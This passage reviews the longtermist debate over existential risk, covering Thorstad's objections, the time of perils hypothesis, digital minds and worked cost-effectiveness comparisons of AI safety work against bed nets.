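Thorstad draws on the economists Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, whose chapter in *Essays on Longtermism* (2025) deals with catastrophes that kill many people but not everyone. Longtermists usually consider these far less serious than extinction because they expect the survivors to repopulate the world. In standard economic models, however, parents decide how many children to have based on their own wages and wealth, regardless of the size of the world population. If a nuclear war killed half of all people and destroyed half of all factories, houses and other capital, each survivor would have as much capital as before, so wages and family size would stay the same. The population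 would then always be half what it would have been without the war, and preventing the war would be worth half as much as preventing extinction.

A Malthusian model avoids this result, because survivors with more land each have more children until the population recovers. But in that model, permanently adding usable resources also permanently raises the population, so preventing extinction is still not the only way to have a lasting effect on population size. Alexandrie and Eden dispute that preventing extinction has special priority, though their argument allows that it could be as valuable as longtermists claim.

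### Digital minds and the one percent reply

Declining human fertility is poor evidence about digital minds, possible computer-based minds whose welfare would count morally. Thorstad leaves them out of his population estimates because it is uncertain whether they are possible, how likely they are and what their lives would be worth. But he thinks his argument makes them more important. Longtermists already valued them because a region could support more digital minds than human ones. Their makers could also program them to value expansion, so they might come much closer than humans would to filling the available space. Anyone who cares about creating large populations, he writes, may then want to put the development and safety of digital minds ahead of the safety and well-being of future humans. He leaves readers to judge that conclusion.

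In the thread that Mathers started, Greenblatt notes that various people want to create vast numbers of digital minds and that no group clearly opposes them. He concludes that a very large population is not vanishingly unlikely. Even if its chance is only 1%, the expected number of future lives falls by just two orders of magnitude, from 10^36 to 10^34.

In a podcast interview quoted in Mathers's thread, Thorstad said he had rewritten part of his section on demography because of replies like this. He accepts that the longtermists' argument would still hold if any one of his objections cut their estimates by a few orders of magnitude, but he asks whether it would hold after all the cuts combined.

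With a risk of 1% per century, Tarsney's speed and 300 million people at each star, the settled stars would hold about 1.7 × 10^16 human lives in expectation, assuming a hundred years per life. Thorstad's slower speed reduces this to 2 × 10^12. If such a future has a 1% chance of happening, the expected number falls to 2 × 10^10, about the same as the births that Spears and Geruso expect on Earth. Digital minds would make the number much larger. In a scenario that Tarsney takes from Bostrom, computers built around a star support the equivalent of 10^25 happy human lives at a time. Replacing the 300 million settlers with that number, and changing nothing else, raises the expected total from 2 × 10^10 to about 7 × 10^26.

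## A small chance of lasting safety, and the case for work on AI risk

Longtermists can respond to Thorstad's first two corrections with the time of perils hypothesis, which says that today's high risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, who imagined that civilisations gain the power to destroy themselves and then either learn to limit its use or perish.

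*High risk, low reward* works out how much the hypothesis has to deliver. Suppose that risk stays at r for N centuries, starting with this one, and then drops permanently. If humanity can expect V more centuries after the drop, a relative cut of f in this century's risk gains

f × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × V centuries.

The first part is the gain during the dangerous period, and this gain is always less than one century. In the second part, f × r is the absolute size of the cut, and (1 − r)^(N−1) is the chance of surviving the other dangerous centuries.

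If risk is 20% per century, a relative cut of 10% lowers this century's risk by two percentage points. If the danger lasts two centuries and risk then drops to 0.01% per century, the cut gains 160 centuries. If the danger lasts twenty centuries, the gain is only about three. If it lasts two centuries but risk drops only to 1%, the gain is 1.6. The drop therefore has to be both soon and steep for the cut to gain much. Thorstad compares a long dangerous period to a 20% chance of dying every day for a year. Such a person will almost certainly die whatever precautions they take, whereas precautions make good sense if the danger lasts only a weekend.

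The drop in risk also has to last. In an online comment on an earlier version of the paper, Thorstad suggested that risk might fall but flare up from time to time, since today's destructive technologies are unlikely to be the last. If risk returned to 20% in one century out of every hundred, a future of ten thousand safe centuries would shrink to about 500 centuries in expectation.

### Routes to safety without AI

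Thorstad considers three reasons to expect such a drop. One is that humanity may become wiser. Ord hopes that it will acquire virtues such as patience and unity, but Thorstad doubts that these would reduce risk enough. China and India each contain more than 15% of the world's people, so if people in either country came to care about everyone in the world as well as their compatriots, the number of people they cared about would grow less than sevenfold, while the hypothesis requires risk to fall by several orders of magnitude.

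Another reason is economic growth. In a 2020 model by Leopold Aschenbrenner, risk rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, extra consumption is worth less to them and they have more to lose, so they move labour and research into safety. Under some conditions, risk then falls exponentially towards zero. Thorstad counts this among the best arguments for the hypothesis. He objects that new technology, not consumption, drives the risks that worry pessimists most. He adds that safety technology can be dangerous too, since a system that deflects asteroids away from Earth could also steer them towards it. The model also assumes that societies divide their resources optimally, which they may well not do.

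The last reason is space settlement. Thorstad replies that settlement mainly protects against natural disasters, which Ord thinks have a one-in-ten-thousand chance of destroying humanity's future over the next century, compared with one in six for all risks together. A hostile AI or an engineered disease could travel between planets. Rendall (2024) answers in *Space settlement and the time of perils* that some settlers would deliberately cut themselves off and that only a minority of settlements would have to survive. A commenter objected that an AI able to wipe out humanity on Earth could probably reach the rest of the solar system, since even today's spacecraft can get to Pluto in ten years.

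These are good reasons to doubt that risk will fall soon, but they don't show that it won't. Thorstad called the hypothesis "probably false" in the abstract of his 2022 working paper, but in the later version he concluded that the arguments for it are inconclusive.

### Is a one percent chance enough?

Chappell (2025), in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out*, argues that neither conclusion is enough to defeat the longtermist. Someone who gives 99% credence to a model with a short future and 1% to a model with a vast one has to average the two, and the vast future dominates the average. Calculating from the most likely model alone is a mistake. Chappell says a critic can rule out high stakes only by showing that a vast future is vanishingly unlikely or that some equally weighty possibility cancels it out.

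The blogger Bentham's Bulldog makes a similar argument with much larger numbers. He assigns a 0.01% chance to Bostrom's estimate of 10^52 future people, which gives an expected 10^48 people. Cutting extinction risk by one part in 10^20 then adds 10^28 expected lives. Even if Thorstad's corrections make this a hundred times less valuable, it still far exceeds anything a conventional charity could achieve.

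Thorstad had already conceded part of this in the comment where he raised the possibility of flare-ups. He agreed there that even a one-in-a-million chance that a strong version of the hypothesis is true gives astronomical value under many assumptions.

An illustrative example shows how much depends on those assumptions. Suppose that risk is 20% per century and that we cut this century's AI risk by 0.1 percentage points. With constant risk, the gain is 0.001/0.2, or 0.005 centuries, which is about six months. Now suppose there is a probability p that surviving this century brings L safe centuries, and that otherwise the risk stays at 20%. The gain becomes

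0.001 × [(1 − p)/0.2 + p × L] centuries.

| Chance of lasting safety | Gain if safety lasts 10,000 centuries | Gain if it lasts 10 million centuries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| One in a million | 0.00501 | 0.015 |
| One in 10,000 | 0.006 | 1.005 |
| 1% | 0.105 | 100 |

A 1% chance of 10,000 safe centuries makes the cut worth 21 times what it is worth with constant risk. A one-in-a-million chance adds almost nothing unless safety lasts for millions of centuries, and even a billion years of safety only triples the gain. Such a small chance is astronomically valuable only if the future also contains far more people than Earth does now. Chappell is right that "probably false" doesn't settle the matter, but the value of the cut depends heavily on whether the right probability is 1% or one in a million.

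A commenter on Chappell's post, tobycrisford, at first thought 1% might be the overconfident figure, because anyone who takes a very long future seriously seems to need an absurdly low extinction risk in each distant century. He withdrew the objection when he realised that risk only has to fall in proportion to the number of centuries survived. If the risk is 20% now and 1/(N + 4) in the Nth century from now, it doesn't reach 1% until the 96th century, yet the expected length of the future is infinite.

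However, the expected total grows toward infinity very slowly. Over a billion years, the same formula gives about 58 centuries, compared with four at a constant 20% risk. A slow decline in risk makes the expected future about fifteen times as long, which is not enough for astronomical value unless the population also grows.

### Shedding zeroes

In December 2025, Thorstad answered Chappell and Bentham's Bulldog in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, a post on his blog Reflective Altruism. He calls their argument the "nontrivial probability gambit" and objects that they assign a probability to the hypothesis without giving new evidence for it.

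The largest estimates need a strong version of the hypothesis, in which existential risk is now 10% to 20% per century, falls by four or five orders of magnitude within a few centuries, and then stays low without exception for a million or even a billion years. Thorstad doesn't think it obvious that this combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 10^-15. There are countless strong claims about the far future that can't all be true, so most must have tiny probabilities. His comic example is a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. He would happily give this a probability below 10^-100.

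The comparison is unfair in one respect, because nobody is trying to make carols compulsory, whereas people want to avoid extinction and will probably go on wanting to. Many different arrangements might also achieve it. The longtermist doesn't need every claim on Thorstad's list, either. If risk is already low, an absolute cut of a given size is worth more, though a large cut may no longer be possible. The claim that risk will stay low for a million years without exception is much harder to support, and the effect of occasional flare-ups shows how heavily the longtermist's case depends on it.

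Chappell replied in the comments that the time of carols is not remotely as credible as the time of perils. He also objected to Thorstad's demand for evidence, because people disagree about which claims are implausible to begin with and Thorstad can't simply treat his own starting point as the default. Chappell thinks some of Thorstad's assumptions are themselves extreme, and adds that house fires are also unlikely but still worth insuring against. Each puts the burden of proof on the other. Someone with no firm view could reasonably give lasting safety a chance of a few percent or far less, and the formula doesn't determine which figure is right.

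Thorstad also replies that longtermists can make this argument only so many times. He calls combining objections "shedding zeroes", because each objection removes some orders of magnitude from the value of longtermist projects. Giving lasting safety a 1% chance removes two zeroes. Doubts about very large populations, about whether to maximise expected value and about competing moral duties may each remove more.

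The larger the future longtermists expect, the more their estimates of cost-effectiveness can shrink before bed nets become the better choice. On Todd's estimate of $100 billion per percentage point, reducing existential risk by 0.1 percentage points costs about $10 billion. With a 1% chance of 10,000 safe centuries, and ten billion people in each, that saves about a billion lives in expectation, at $10 each. This is 500 times as cost-effective as bed nets at $5,000 per life, so three more tenfold reductions would make bed nets the better choice. If safety lasts ten million centuries instead, each life costs about a cent, and it would take six tenfold reductions. Bentham's Bulldog's estimate would take many more, but his figure of 10^52 people relies on digital minds.

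Thorstad adds that repeated concessions especially weaken two common defences of longtermism. The first responds to philosophers who would ignore very small probabilities, with proposed thresholds ranging from about 10^-5 down to 5 × 10^-16. Greaves and MacAskill reply that society's chance of affecting the far future is much higher than the small risks people sensibly guard against, such as those of cycling without a helmet. Thorstad answers that the best-case scenarios also depend on uncertain claims about risk, population and ethics, and that multiplying the probabilities of these claims together could take the result below even the lowest threshold. The second defence is that sufficiently high stakes outweigh most competing duties. This requires longtermist projects to be far better than the alternatives, which leaves less room for concessions.

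### AI as danger and safeguard

*High risk, low reward* leaves out what may be the most important route to safety. In a footnote, Thorstad mentions the argument that AI could end the time of perils by putting civilisation under the control of a single entity able to manage the other risks, but he sets it aside because it raises too many questions for one paper. Pessimists also consider AI one of the largest dangers. If both views are right, work on AI safety could remove a major threat and help protect against the rest.

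Matthew Rendall built a broader critique around this in April 2024. *Extinction risk and longtermism* argues that AI is a transition risk, one that humanity faces while passing from one state to another. An asteroid could strike in any century, but superintelligent AI may be a danger we have to survive only once. A friendly superintelligence with a permanent advantage over its rivals might then neutralise the other threats. Rendall thinks it reasonable to put the chance that something will ensure our long-term survival at 5% or 10%. When a commenter asked why he chose 5% and not 0.5% or 50%, he answered, "Just my subjective judgement." Thorstad complains about exactly this, though Rendall added that he was fairly confident 0.5% would be too low.

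The longtermist's case gets only modestly stronger if AI is a one-time danger. Suppose that AI accounts for half of a 20% extinction risk this century and then stops being dangerous, while the other risks stay at 10% per century. Cutting AI risk now by 0.1 percentage points gains 0.01 centuries, compared with 0.005 if the total risk stayed at 20% per century. The gain is still small because something else will probably cause extinction within a thousand years or so. For the gain to be astronomical, AI would have to end the other dangers too.

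Carl Shulman gave reasons to expect this in a September 2022 comment, which Pablo reproduces in *Duration of the time of perils*. Shulman thinks extinction risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Wealth and technology would protect people from natural disasters and nuclear winter, and cheap detection and sterilisation would stop biological attacks. Local production and space settlement would make civilisation harder to destroy. AI that shares human goals would block AI that doesn't, and could enforce treaties against weapons of mass destruction for billions of years.

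Many of these protections don't require superintelligence, which makes the case broader than Rendall's. But the claim that safety would last for billions of years depends heavily on stable institutions and on AI that remains powerful and trustworthy. Technology could also create new dangers as fast as it removes old ones. Nuclear weapons, for example, have been a danger ever since they were invented. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, predicts that advanced AI will bring better tools for coordination and government, but also new bioweapons, drone swarms and the risk that whoever controls superintelligence will seize power.

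Thorstad is more sceptical about superintelligence itself. According to Chappell, he finds the idea that it could radically improve safety "gag-inducingly counterintuitive". In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human relies on growth assumptions its defenders haven't supported. One of his arguments, described in *Summary: Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, is that fifty years of hardware improvements have brought diminishing gains in intelligence. He has since said that this is only one of five reasons for doubt, not a decisive obstacle. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* takes the middle position that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change AI's abilities quickly enough to matter for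 safety.

If these doubts are right and AI can't improve itself quickly, it is less likely to overpower humanity, but also less likely to end other risks soon. A slower path could still lead to Shulman's safe world, but the dangerous period would last longer, and the value of acting now falls by a fifth for each additional century at 20% risk.

AI had advanced very quickly by late 2026, since Shulman, Rendall and Thorstad made these arguments between 2022 and 2024. This progress makes it more plausible that highly capable systems will arrive soon, so both the danger and any protection may come earlier than a sceptic would have expected. It is much weaker evidence that risk will then fall by several orders of magnitude and stay low. That depends on whether people can keep such systems safe, and on how people and their successors use them over a very long time.

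### The people alive today

The case for AI safety doesn't depend on a vast future. With about eight billion people alive, cutting the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves eight million of them in expectation. *High risk, low reward* accepts that some work on existential risk may be cheap enough to justify by its benefits to people alive today, and says that the paper's arguments do little to challenge such work.

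At $5,000 per life, saving eight million people with bed nets would cost $40 billion. AI safety is the better buy if it can save as many lives in expectation for less. On Todd's estimate, it would cost $10 billion, or $1,250 per life. Greaves and MacAskill more cautiously suggest that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would have at least a one in 100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI. At that minimum, if the catastrophe would be extinction, the spending saves 80,000 present lives in expectation at $12,500 each, and bed nets are the better choice.

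Counting future generations changes this, even without a time of perils. If the risk stays at 20% per century and each century has ten billion lives, the same $1 billion saves about 500,000 lives at $2,000 each, which is again cheaper than bed nets.

These comparisons are rough. Bed nets mostly protect young children, who have more years left than the average person, and a catastrophe late in the century would kill fewer of the people alive today. The estimates of what money can achieve are also little more than informed guesses. But they differ by a factor of ten, not dozens of orders of magnitude, so better evidence about which safety work is effective could settle the comparison.

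### Factors that nobody has counted

Even these smaller calculations may omit something important. According to *Summary: Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk*, Thorstad's main complaint is that models neglect parameters. If leading models overlooked background risk and population decline, they may have overlooked other factors too, and Thorstad takes this as a reason to be unsure of any such model, including a corrected one. Estimates of the risk itself are also uncertain. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, distinguishes risk from uncertainty in estimates of the chance that AI will destroy humanity, and warns that simple models treating our protections as a series of layers have limitations.

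"Cluelessness" is the view that we can't tell whether our actions will make the far future better or worse. Chappell thinks this should have little influence on decisions. If one model gives no guidance and another implies that preventing a nuclear war is probably good for the future, giving the second model some credence is enough to favour prevention. Anthony DiGiovanni replied that this works only if we can assign precise probabilities. If the expected value of an action could lie anywhere between hugely negative and hugely positive, we still can't say whether it is better than doing nothing after adding a small reason in its favour.
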